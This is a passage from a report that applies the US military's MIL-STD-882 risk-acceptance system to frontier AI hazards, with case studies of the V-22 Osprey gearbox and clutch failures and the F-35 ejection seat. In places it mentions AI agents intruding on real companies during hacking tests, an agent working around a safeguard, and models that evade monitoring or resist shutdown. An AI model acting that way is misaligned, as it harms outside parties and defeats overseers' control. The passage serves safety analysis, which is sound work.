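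Krisper and Clemens show that raters have a motive and an opportunity to shade their ratings, but not how often they do so. A developer could check its own log for signs of shading. If raters are under pressure, estimates should cluster just below 0.1% and one in a million, with few just above. This test works only if the log records numbers, because a rating of Remote does not show how close the estimate was to Occasional.

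As a partial safeguard, the Air Force requires a technical authority to approve the severity and probability ratings before anyone accepts the risk, and the bulletin singles out attempts to downgrade Serious or High risks. For an aircraft already in service, though, a delegate can approve a hazard initially rated Medium. A hazard that a program underrates from the start therefore gets a lighter check than one it downgrades later.

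In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), military officers Gregorian and Yoo propose replacing the probability axis with a rating of how well a program has mitigated a hazard. The rating would treat design changes, detection with a response, and training and procedures as separate kinds of mitigation. A reviewer can more easily check that a shutdown mechanism exists than that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. But the mechanism might not work against a model that resists shutdown, and the severity cap would remain.

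## Requiring more analysis and testing where probability cannot be estimated

Engineers cannot use the risk matrix to rate a hazard without a probability, but MIL-STD-882 states that they rarely have a reliable one for software. According to the Department of Defense, the chance that a single software function will fail "cannot be based on historical data". Most software is written for one application, so the failures of older programs do little to predict those of a new one.

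The standard therefore has a separate procedure for software. Engineers rate how much harm a function could cause and how much control it has, and the two ratings determine the level of rigor, which is how thoroughly they must analyze and test the function. They don't have to estimate a probability at this stage, which makes the procedure promising for AI hazards that have never occurred.

### From control to required work

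Engineers first list the functions whose failure could contribute to a mishap. They then give each one a software control category:

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to step in safely |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
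| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazardous condition |
| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety information, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor provides safety information |

Suppose the Army adds software that opens and closes the generator's fuel valve, and a fault could start a fatal fire. If nothing else can cut off the fuel, the software is in category 1. A separate heat switch that cuts off the fuel in time would put the software in category 2. Category 3 would require the operator to confirm each command and independent backups to cover every way the fire could start.

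The control category and the severity category together give a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index fixes the minimum work, and also the risk level that the program must record if it leaves any of that work undone:

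| Index | Required work | Risk level if unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

For the generator, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, so engineers still have to analyze the code if they add the heat switch. Requiring the operator's confirmation, with the backups, lowers the index to 2. An index of 1 means that the function needs the most scrutiny, not that the design is unacceptable.

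A 2017 briefing to the NDIA pointed out that the standard does not specify what a code analysis must contain or what evidence it must produce. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is more detailed. Engineers trace each safety requirement through the design to the code that implements it, and they analyze the code itself for the most critical functions. A program may change the list of tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve, but an AI company that builds a model for its own products has no separate buyer who could object to a change.

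### What happens to unfinished work

When required work is missing, the program manager can either pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk at the level given in the table. For index 1, that level is the most senior tier.

This rule makes missing evidence count against the program. It also partly fixes the routing failure that let a program manager accept an extinction risk rated Improbable. If software could cause the extinction and its index 1 tasks are incomplete, the program must record the software's contribution as High, whatever the estimated probability. Once the program completes those tasks, the rating depends on the probability estimate again.

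### Counting interlocks

Analysis and testing often uncover defects, and someone then has to rate them. An optional table in the standard does this by counting interlocks, which are independent mechanisms that can stop a defect from causing a mishap. For some of these ratings, a human action can count as well. If the possible mishap is Catastrophic or Critical, the ratings are:

| Independent interlocks remaining | Risk level |
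|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

The table uses no probabilities, but its logic depends on safeguards failing independently. Three interlocks that each fail once in 100 uses will all fail together about once in a million uses if their failures are unrelated, but once in 100 if the same fault disables all three.

In the cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026, network isolation was largely the only barrier between the AI agent and real companies. Because the connection was open, no interlock remained, and the defect would rate High if a break-in could cause Critical or Catastrophic harm. Suppose a developer isolates the network, blocks traffic to unlisted computers, and adds a monitor that halts suspicious runs. These three interlocks would give a Low rating. But if one settings file controls both the isolation and the blocking, a single error defeats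 both, so they count as one interlock. The total is then two, and the risk is Medium.

An AI agent, unlike a leaking fuel hose, can also look for ways around an interlock. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar when it needed an email address. A developer should therefore count an interlock as a safeguard only after testers have let a capable agent try to get past it.

### The outside-intrusion hazard under index 1

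The function to rate is the agent's choice of commands during a hacking exercise. Its severity is Catastrophic if the agent could reach systems where a break-in would cost $10 million. The control category is 1 if nobody can intervene in time and 2 if a monitor can, but a Catastrophic function gets index 1 either way. The severity rating matters more, because analysts who relied on the modest damage in 2026 might choose Marginal, which gives index 3 and requires no analysis of design or code.

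Much of the index 1 work is feasible. In a requirements analysis, engineers would ask which computers the agent may attack and how the test enforces that limit. In an architecture analysis, they would trace the connections between the model, its tools and the network, which should reveal the open internet link. They can also review the design of the monitors and the training method.

The procedure breaks down at code analysis. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), by two Navy engineers and a colleague, explains that index 1 calls for code-level methods such as modified condition/decision coverage, which tests whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the result on its own. If a program opens a valve when pressure is low and temperature is normal, testers change one condition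 at a time and check whether the valve still opens. A neural network's code is largely repeated arithmetic, and its behavior comes from numbers adjusted during training, so testers could check every line without learning when the agent would attack a real company. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that completing the full set of tasks for such a function would "likely be impossible".

The standard defines software to include the data that enable a computer to do its job, so engineers must analyze a network's trained weights as well as the program that runs it. This analysis is meant to provide enough confidence that the function will perform as required, but reviewing the program's arithmetic alone reveals almost nothing about the agent's choices.

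The code task therefore stays incomplete, and the risk defaults to High. More funding would not help, because nobody knows how to do the missing work. High is a sensible rating for a new and poorly understood agent. As a permanent rule, however, it would give an agent the same rating whether its developer had tested it for months or hardly at all.

### Whether the categories apply to AI agents

The control categories refer to hardware, which suits missile-steering software, but an agent in a hacking exercise mostly controls other software. A developer that wanted to avoid the analysis and testing could claim that its agent has no safety impact, which gives index 5 even when the severity is Catastrophic.

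That claim would be weak. Servers are hardware, and the standard counts financial loss and damage to property as harm. Nagy and Sivapragasam found that the use of AI does not change how engineers assign the severity, the control category or the index, but their test case, a pair of fictional robots delivering dangerous packages, involved hardware. A developer could settle the question by changing "hardware" to "physical or digital systems". The standard permits approved changes to these tables, and its guidance recommends that the changed tables require at least as much work as the originals.

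The categories don't suit the bioweapon hazard. The model provides information and a person decides what to do with it, so the natural choice is category 4, which gives index 3 at Catastrophic severity. A model that could help kill millions would therefore need less analysis than an agent that might cost a company $10 million. A human decision counts as protection in these categories because an operator normally wants to prevent a mishap, but this reasoning fails when the person is a bioterrorist. When rating misuse, a developer should ignore any human who might be the attacker and count only independent safeguards.

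Category 1 is the appropriate rating for loss of control. The category depends on whether people can intervene, and the hazard in the log entry is a system that evades monitoring and shutdown. A developer could cite its shutdown procedure to justify category 2, or human approval of every action to justify category 3, but both justifications leave out the hazard by assuming that those controls work.

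### Giving the AI less control

Since engineers cannot complete the code analysis, Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the AI's control over anything dangerous. They would first ask whether ordinary code could do the job. If it can't, the developer must justify the AI's autonomy and explain why a person or a conventional program cannot check its decisions. For Catastrophic hazards, they aim for category 3, which lowers the index to 2 and removes the requirement to analyze the code.

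In a hacking exercise, a conventional program that blocks every unlisted address would be more reliable than a person who approves each new target before the agent contacts it. One model in the 2026 incidents scanned about 9,000 targets, and anyone asked to approve that many would soon stop reading the requests. But many customers buy AI agents because the agents work without supervision, so each reduction in autonomy makes the product less useful.

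### What could replace code analysis

Khlaaf argues that methods for assuring AI must extend to data lineage, the history of a model's training data, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The Army has funded early work on this. Werner (2023) reports in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* that two companies received six-month contracts. One focused on standard records for datasets and models, and the other developed measurements such as the share of missing values, the accuracy of labels and the balance between classes.

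Such measurements suit a model that sorts images into known types of vehicle. They are less useful for a language model, because most of its training text has no correct label. Data records could still show whether the developer removed detailed virology papers, which is relevant to the bioweapon hazard. Those records could not rule out dangerous knowledge, though, because the model might piece it together from other sources.

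Evaluations provide more direct evidence. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better instructions or tools might have led to success. A testing guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) explains that results from particular AI tests are hard to generalize because small changes in the input can alter a model's output, the model may be opaque, and developers often change the system quickly.

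Evaluations can also help explain a failure, as Anthropic's re-runs of the 2026 intrusions did. Engineers analyze ordinary code partly for the same reason, to learn which conditions lead to dangerous behavior. But Anthropic knew which situations to recreate because the intrusions had already happened.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls for rigorous red-teaming against deceptive inputs and poisoned training data. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attackers lacked time or skill. Khlaaf objects that AI companies misuse the term. In cybersecurity, a red team tests whether an organization can detect and respond to an attack, but AI companies usually probe a model for harmful outputs and then update it. For the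 outside-intrusion hazard, a developer needs to probe the model to check whether the agent will attack a real company, and to red-team its own organization to check whether staff would notice.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, is the closest equivalent to reading code. Researchers can link some internal patterns to recognizable concepts, but they cannot fully explain how a large model chooses its actions. A pattern associated with deception would be a good reason to investigate, but the absence of any known pattern would not show that the model is safe.

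Outside review makes the evidence less dependent on the developer's claims, though it cannot supply a missing method. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, suggests asking whether independent reviewers will check the training and test data and validate the AI's success rate. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's own test of Mythos 5 revealed that the problem went beyond Anthropic's misconfigured exercises.

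All five methods can reveal dangerous behavior, but none can show that a model has no more of it, so they cannot yet fully replace code analysis. A developer should leave the default at High for an autonomous agent with Catastrophic potential and attach the results to the risk assessment. The official could then distinguish a well-tested agent from a barely tested one with the same rating.

### How the Army is adapting its process

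Army engineers had recognized the problem by 2022, when Schumeg's *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* reported that the level of rigor "requires adaptation" for AI. The center planned to define levels of autonomy, a criticality index and required tasks for AI systems. By September 2023, Werner was describing a plan with more than 100 activities to reduce the risks of releasing AI systems to soldiers.

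The Army's aviation and missile command has begun revising its software safety regulation for AI. Mutuel's 2024 briefing describes a process that covers severity, control authority, level of rigor and defect assessment. It identifies concerns at each stage of development, such as whether training covers safety-relevant situations and whether the models used for training and testing are independent of each other.

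Mutuel's office also sorts AI systems into six levels, from tools that assist people to systems whose decisions nobody can override. It expects release requests for systems at every level except the last. An AI agent that nobody was watching would probably still count as overridable, because staff could stop it. The military standard's categories are stricter because they depend on whether a safeguard has time to intervene.

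The Navy has funded a more detailed set of tasks. Green describes 14 of them, which Nagy developed for five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence a program needs. Each task consists of questions for the developer. In an earlier example, Nagy and Sivapragasam asked whether corrupted data from another program would call for more training examples, and whether those examples would resemble real corruption.

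These efforts now face pressure to move faster. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered rapid adoption of AI and set a 30-day requirement for "AI Model Parity" (Courtney, 2026). Courtney argues that such orders set deadlines without fixing long-standing problems in how the services buy AI. Frequent model updates would make careful analysis harder. For each software release, a checklist in the U.S. Army's *The Safe Advantage* has engineers ask whether they have assigned the required tasks to new or modified software and have evidence that the tasks were done.

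### Whether rigor measures effort or safety

A program can complete every required task and still release dangerous software. Khlaaf likewise warns that rigorous techniques alone do not adequately eliminate failures in conventional software. The incomplete-task rule penalizes a missing analysis but has no separate penalty for a poor one. An AI developer could therefore run thousands of easy evaluations, mark the task complete and avoid the default rating.

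One reply is that the standard does not treat completed work as proof of safety. Engineers must log any hazards they find, and the guidance advises them to treat insufficient evidence as a risk. A thorough architecture review makes the system safer if it finds an open internet connection and someone closes it. An auditor can also check the required work, whereas a probability of one in a million may have no evidence to support it.

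Kapusta and colleagues' framework offers a way to judge the quality of the work by requiring an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim. The main claim is that the system will achieve its purpose within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. For a hacking exercise, the developer would have to explain why its tests support the claim that the agent cannot reach real companies. Many easy evaluations would add little to that argument. An assurance case can also expose gaps between separate reviews. In one of the framework's examples, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts without realizing that a deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously.

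The objection remains strong against any rule that automatically lowers a risk rating once the tasks are complete, because no one has shown that moving from index 2 work to index 1 work cuts an AI model's failure rate by any particular amount. The objection is much weaker against the rule for incomplete work, which requires only that ignorance about a dangerous function not count as evidence of safety.

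### Safeguards triggered by capability

The safety frameworks of AI companies also require more work as the potential harm grows, but they base their requirements on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for the company to protect the model from theft and, before releasing it, to argue in a safety case that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

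Anthropic's policy, like the incomplete-task rule, led to more caution when evidence was lacking. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore applied its stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and stronger security against theft.

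The frameworks require safeguards and set a goal for them, such as sufficiently minimizing severe harm, but let the developer judge whether it has met the goal. The military standard instead specifies kinds of analysis and testing, without setting a maximum failure rate. A developer could combine the two by using a framework's capability threshold to trigger safeguards and the standard's criticality index to determine how thoroughly engineers must examine them.

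Capability thresholds can also miss hazards that come from a model's access. A model of modest ability could do great damage if it controlled a hospital's computers, and its control category would reflect that. Safeguards tied to release also don't cover harm during testing, which is when the models in the 2026 incidents caused harm, with their usual protections against hacking turned off. MIL-STD-882 requires separate risk acceptance for a test, so testing the models in that configuration would have needed an official's approval.

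## How Pentagon officials have accepted risk in practice

The Pentagon publishes few of its risk acceptances, but accidents, leaked documents and congressional inquiries have exposed some of them. The fullest record concerns the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Officials had known about two serious hazards in the aircraft for more than a decade before crashes linked to them killed 13 people in 2022 and 2023.

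### Flawed gears in the V-22

The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy fly about 430 Ospreys between them. A joint program office within Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages the aircraft for all three. Each Osprey has two rotors, and a gearbox connects each rotor to an engine. Some of the gears contain inclusions, impurities in the steel that can start a crack and are often too small for inspectors to detect. If a gearbox fails in flight, its rotor can lose all thrust, which rolls the aircraft over.

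NAVAIR and the manufacturers had known about the inclusions since 2011, according to The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024), which draws on unpublished risk assessments. In the decade before the fatal crash of 2023, the inclusions caused ten components to fail in flight, though all ten aircraft landed safely.

Engineers at Bell, which is responsible for the gearboxes, estimated the chance of a crash from the historical rate of cracks and the weight of the critical gears, since a heavier gear is more likely to contain an inclusion. They then had to guess how often a cracked gear would destroy the gearbox before the pilot could land, and in 2014 they settled on half the time. They assumed that in the other half, metal chips in the oil would trigger a cockpit warning and the pilot would land promptly.

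The estimates ranged from 0.1 to more than 1 catastrophic failure per million flight hours. The program set the boundary between Improbable and Remote at 1 per million, so the estimate helped determine whether the risk was Medium or Serious, and therefore who had to accept it. The result also depended on the share of flight time aircraft would spend over open water, where a pilot cannot land quickly. In 2020 the engineers assumed 80% for Navy Ospreys, which raised the estimate to almost 8 failures per million flight hours. By 2022 they had lowered that assumption to 40%.

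The main ratings and decisions were:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012, 2014 and 2020 | Assessments rate gearbox risks Catastrophic and Remote, which makes them Serious |
| 2022 | An assessment of steel with one particular defect gives a Medium rating |
| November 2023 | A gearbox fails off Japan and eight people die |
| March 2024 | The program office formally accepts the overall inclusion risk, and the fleet returns to restricted flight |
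| December 2024 | A new assessment again gives a Serious rating, and commanders from all three services sign acknowledgments |

An official at the program executive officer level must sign for a Serious risk, after the users have concurred. After the crash, an Air Force investigator asked the program office's principal for safety whether anyone had completed acceptances with the Air Force for the Serious risks of 2014 and 2020. The official knew of none and replied, "Those risks were not processed." Air Force crews had therefore flown for years with Serious risks that, as far as this official knew, their service had never accepted.

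The March 2024 acceptance came about 12 years after the first Serious rating. In an account quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025), NAVAIR attributes the decision to the program office but does not name the person who signed, so the public still cannot identify who took responsibility.

### The crash off Japan

The Air Force crew received its first warning of metal chips 49 minutes before the crash on November 29, 2023. Under the rules, the crew was to land as soon as practical after the third warning, but the pilot could decide whether to continue the mission. A suitable airfield was about ten miles away. The pilot kept going towards Okinawa, about 300 nautical miles across open water, and diverted only after a more serious warning. The gearbox failed on the approach to the alternative airfield.

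The accident board found that the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions both caused the crash. Its report, *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, also lists inadequate risk management as a substantial contributing factor. As part of that finding, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*, the board concluded that safety assessments received "insufficient treatment at the program level" and that the services had not learned enough about those assessments. Nobody had changed the training on how crews should react to gearbox warnings.

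Bell's engineers assumed in their risk estimate that pilots would land promptly, but the flight rules allowed them to stay in the air. One airman told investigators that he had not expected chips to lead so quickly to the loss of a rotor. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it rated an agent low-risk on the assumption that customers would check its actions, but never told them to do so.

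The board did not find that a signed acceptance would have prevented the crash. Damage to the gearbox hid the origin of the crack, but a separate, unpublished safety investigation considered an inclusion in the metal the most likely cause. The earlier assessments had also underestimated the danger from the gear that failed. It was one of five, and engineers had assumed the other four could carry the load. Tests after the crash showed that a crack in such a gear could destroy the gearbox in as little as five minutes.

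The missing step still probably mattered. To get the Air Force to accept the risk, the program office would have had to show it the assessments, and the Air Force could then have tightened its own rules. After the crash, it did tighten them, and crews must now land as soon as practical after the first chip warning and stay within 30 minutes of a landing site.

The acknowledgments of December 2024 followed another gear failure, in which the aircraft landed safely. The Air Current reports that the new assessment put the rate of catastrophic failures at up to 7.45 per million flight hours, about 75 times the limit in the Pentagon's airworthiness handbook. A cleaner type of steel should cut failures by 85%, to about 1.1 per million, which would still be just above the threshold for Serious. The commanders who signed knew all this and evidently decided that the Osprey's speed and range justified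 the risk. MIL-STD-882 calls for this kind of informed decision, but accepting the risk did not reduce it.

### Thirteen years of clutch failures

The second hazard is that the clutch between the engine and the gearbox can slip and then suddenly grip again. The surge of power can damage the drive system and make the pilot lose control of the aircraft. The program first saw this failure in 2010 and rated the risk Serious. In June 2022, the same failure caused a crash in California that killed five Marines.

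Staff redesigned the clutch, ran tests, and updated procedures and simulators, but they did not fully understand how the part failed. The Air Current quotes NAVAIR's conclusion that the program had no effective protection against the worst credible outcome until 2023. That year, the program began replacing the assembly containing the clutch after a fixed number of flight hours.

The replacement rule required no new design, so the program could in principle have adopted it much earlier, but its engineers would have needed to know that the part's age mattered. Officials told Congress in February 2026 that the permanent fix, a redesigned assembly, would reach the fleet in late 2027. NAVAIR aims to finish the work by 2034, 24 years after the first failure.

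### Hazards that stayed open for a decade

NAVAIR began a review of the whole V-22 Osprey in September 2023, two months before the crash off Japan, and released it in December 2025. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) reports that the review found 28 unresolved hazards rated Catastrophic in severity. Their average age was more than ten years, the highest in naval aviation. Twelve had a risk level of Serious and 16 had a risk level of Medium. Six of the 12 Serious hazards had already caused 74 in-flight events, including three catastrophic ones.

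According to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025), the review found 12 Class A mishaps, the military's term for the worst accidents, between 2020 and 2024. Material failure contributed to seven. In five, a hazard that engineers had already rated and logged in NAVAIR's risk database had a catastrophic outcome, and people died.

On the same day, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released its own review. Diana Moldafsky, who directs GAO's work on defense capabilities, summarized it for Congress two months later. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, gives the status of the program's 79 risk assessments since 2010:

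- The program had closed 45, after completing its mitigations and accepting whatever risk remained.
- Another 19 were open, and the program had not yet analyzed them or responded with a mitigation.
- It was monitoring the other 15 for trends. Six of these were general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, which it had accepted for the life of the aircraft.

Without those six, the median age of the unresolved assessments was about nine years. GAO counted eight Serious risks among them, according to Marine Corps Times (2025), while NAVAIR counted 12. GAO excluded the general dangers, which may explain part of the difference.

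NAVAIR's count includes some risks that the program had mitigated and accepted but still tracked, such as the danger that the cabin might not withstand a crash. An old entry therefore shows that a hazard has persisted, but not that officials neglected it.

Officials gave GAO several reasons for the delays. Safety projects lacked clear priorities and agreed funding, and the engineering was difficult. Nobody continuously reviewed the plans and deadlines, and the program office told flying units too little about known risks. NAVAIR also blamed a lack of urgency. Both organizations found that the three services had trouble acting together because they had different missions, budgets and tolerance for risk.

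The ratings also did not show how much risk had accumulated. If each of the 12 Serious hazards causes at least one catastrophe per million flight hours, together they cause at least 12, or about one every 83,000 hours. A single hazard with that combined rate would still be rated Remote in probability and Serious in risk. NAVAIR acknowledged that it had no standard for cumulative risk.

Some of the Osprey's risks were never rated on the matrix or accepted by anyone. Flying units had named tired maintenance crews and inexperienced pilots among their top safety concerns, but the program office considered these outside the scope of its process because each service manages its own people. GAO attributed 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious Osprey accidents to human error during operations, and 73 to material failure.

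The defense analyst Robbin Laird disputes GAO's assessment in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025). He argues that the Osprey's long-run accident record is near the middle for American military aviation, and that underfunding, weaker training and strained maintenance have raised accident rates across many fleets. But in five of the nine years GAO examined, the Air Force's Osprey had the highest rate of serious accidents among 37 types of aircraft. NAVAIR reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under its current restrictions.

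### Repairs that kept slipping

The restrictions have lasted much longer than planned. In June 2024 the head of NAVAIR expected them to remain until at least mid-2025. By April 2025 the date had moved to 2026, according to Defense One's *Ospreys won’t return to full flight operations until 2026* (2025). It has since moved to December 2027, Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later Than Initially Projected* reports.

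The first gearboxes with the cleaner steel went into aircraft in January 2026. The next month, a Marine general told Congress that every Osprey would have them by 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026). That looks very unlikely, because the fleet needs about 860 gearboxes, which would take six years at the rate he and a colleague gave of 12 a month. NAVAIR's target of 2033 is more consistent with that rate.

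GAO made five recommendations, including an oversight structure to make sure someone resolves known risks in time. The Pentagon agreed with all of them. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a web page that GAO updates, still listed all five as open in July 2026.

### The F-35's ejection seat

In the F-35 fighter program, officials accepted a risk for some pilots and refused it for others. The jet's ejection seat was supposed to suit anyone weighing 103 to 245 pounds. In 2015, tests showed that when a light pilot ejected at low speed, the opening parachute could break the pilot's neck.

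Safety officials from NAVAIR and Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main contractor, signed a risk assessment on August 27, 2015, that rated the risk Serious for pilots between 136 and 165 pounds. It stated that the program must either accept the risk or restrict more pilots. Christopher Bogdan, who ran the program, signed the acceptance on September 14, according to documents reported by Roll Call (2015). The Air Force and Navy also accepted the risk.

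The risk was High for pilots under 136 pounds. In *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots*, the Air Force called this risk "unacceptable" and barred them from flying the jet, while other pilots continued to fly. Roll Call used historical data on Air Force officers to estimate that about 7% of pilots would be in the High group and 27% in the Serious group. A senior Air Force official then confirmed that with the newest, heavier helmet, the Serious group extended to 199 pounds, which covered most pilots.

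The risk level in this case again depends on whether probability is measured per ejection or per flight hour. Roll Call (2015) reported that a pilot weighing 136 to 165 pounds who ejected during take-off or landing had a 23% chance of major injury or death. Per ejection, that probability is Frequent, which would make a Catastrophic hazard a High risk. But the Air Force expected only one ejection at such low speeds per 100,000 flight hours. Multiplying the two gives 2.3 major injuries or deaths per million flight hours, which is Remote and makes the risk Serious. That matches the official rating, although the program may have calculated it differently.

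The Air Force later lifted the weight limit, citing changes to the seat and a lighter helmet. It had only one upgraded seat for its F-35A fleet when it defended the decision, according to The War Zone's *The U.S. Air Force Only Has One Upgraded Ejection Seat*. The Air Force argued that slow-speed ejections were rare and that it had accepted similar risks with earlier seats.

An internal report obtained by Roll Call (2017) shows that the Air Force's Technical Airworthiness Authority, the engineers who judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly, rejected the official view that the risk in out-of-control ejections was low. They rated it Serious for pilots of up to 150 pounds in some ejections. The Air Force maintained that airworthiness authorities had recommended lifting the limit. Both could be true, since an engineer can rate a risk Serious and still advise a commander to accept it.

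### When a problem reached senior officials

The F-35 case is the better argument for tiered acceptance. After the August 2015 assessment, officials had to either sign or restrict more pilots, and either choice would leave a record. Once reporters had those records, they could ask Bogdan about his own signature. The Air Force's refusal also gave the program a reason to fix the seat, because the jet could not meet its requirement while light pilots were barred from flying it.

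Escalation had led to changes in the Osprey much earlier. After two crashes in 2000 killed 23 Marines, the Secretary of Defense appointed an independent panel to examine the aircraft's safety and combat effectiveness. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) credits the panel with a redesign of key systems and with solutions for vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. But the problem had reached the Secretary because of the crashes, not through a High rating in a risk matrix.

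The Naval Air Systems Command concluded in 2025 that the V-22 Osprey reviews of 2001, 2009 and 2017 had all lacked a way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations, and that the program had completed few of the planned actions.

### How acceptance turns into tolerance

In both programs, accepting the risk allowed flying to continue while engineers worked on a repair. The risk then lasted as long as the repair took, and the standard sets no deadline for repairs. For the Osprey's gears, the December 2024 assessment projected a Serious risk "for the foreseeable future". NAVAIR recommends that officials revalidate accepted risks every year.

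Turnover probably makes these delays worse. Military officers usually change jobs every few years, so a hazard open for nine years has probably outlasted several program managers. But the officials GAO interviewed did not list turnover among the reasons for delay, and its effect on the Osprey is an inference.

The evidence of schedule pressure is a little stronger. Pentagon leaders rejected a warning about starting training flights before the F-35's ejection seat had been fully tested, according to Washington Post reporting carried in HeraldNet's *Ejection seat, helmet flaws plague F-35 fighter*. The documents show that they went ahead with the flights, but not that they did so because of the schedule. With the Osprey, NAVAIR found competition for money and a lack of urgency, and it did not accuse anyone of rushing.

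Poor communication is the best-documented failure. Osprey crews from the three services held no joint conference on emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. A Marine officer told GAO that they relied on "underground" exchanges with other services, and an Air Force officer described relying on friends in other units. The accident board independently found that the gearbox assessments had also been poorly communicated. When risk acceptance stays within a program office, officials can complete the required paperwork while pilots remain unaware of the risk they are taking.

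Since September 2023, NAVAIR has sought the users' concurrence for Medium risks with Catastrophic severity as well as for Serious and High risks, although the standard does not require it for Medium risks. If an AI developer copied this rule, someone outside the program would see an extinction hazard rated Improbable, though the program manager could still accept the risk.

### Whether the signatures make equipment safer

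These cases are not enough to determine whether tiered acceptance prevents accidents or to calculate how often it fails. Auditors and journalists investigate programs in which people have died, and they rarely hear about an executive who refused to accept a risk and sent the engineers back to reduce it. The Osprey's gear assessments became public only after a crash, and the F-35's only after reporters obtained them.

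The Osprey's program office, however, reports that it has eliminated 29 Catastrophic risks since 2006 and downgraded five Serious ones. This is a substantial record if the figures are right, but it doesn't show how many of those fixes happened because an official declined to accept the risk. Engineers might have made most of them anyway.

A fair test would compare similar programs with and without the tiers. That is difficult inside the Pentagon, where risk acceptance has been central to the standard since 1977. Researchers could instead compare hazards just above and just below the threshold for a more senior official's signature. If seniority helps, programs should fix the hazards just above the threshold sooner. Data on the Osprey offer little support for this, since GAO found that its Serious risks had been open for a median of ten years and its Medium risks for nearly nine. But Serious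 hazards may also be harder to fix, and one aircraft is too small a sample.

The cases show only that a required signature can force a decision when someone presents the risk to the right official, as happened with the F-35. The requirement has no effect if nobody processes the form, and it does not provide funding for a fix such as a new gearbox.

### The acquisition reform of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has since reorganized the offices that sign for many of these risks. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a reform of how the military buys equipment, with speed as its main aim. Portfolio acquisition executives are replacing program executive officers and are meant to have more freedom to trade off cost, speed and performance across related programs. The reform also calls for a shift to "calculated risk-taking". The Air Force renamed its program executive officers in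 July 2026.

The reform has not changed the acceptance tiers, so a Serious risk still requires acceptance by an official at the same level, whatever that official's new title.

"Calculated risk-taking" need not put crews in more danger, because a program can take a chance on a new supplier or an unfinished design without changing any hazard's rating. More control over money could improve safety, since shifting budgets delayed the Osprey's repairs. But the executives under orders to deliver faster also decide whether to accept Serious risks, and refusing one slows them down. If they become more willing to accept these risks, outsiders may not find out until after a crash.

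## Deciding who inside an AI company may accept which risk

At AI companies too, the executives who want to release a model usually decide whether its risks are acceptable. The companies' safety frameworks show who else takes part. The main ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May was still the foundation of its approach; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026); and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025).

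| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can step in | Does a higher risk go to a higher rank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | The same experts, after criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if the decision relies heavily on a comparison with competitors |
| OpenAI | Technical staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | No |
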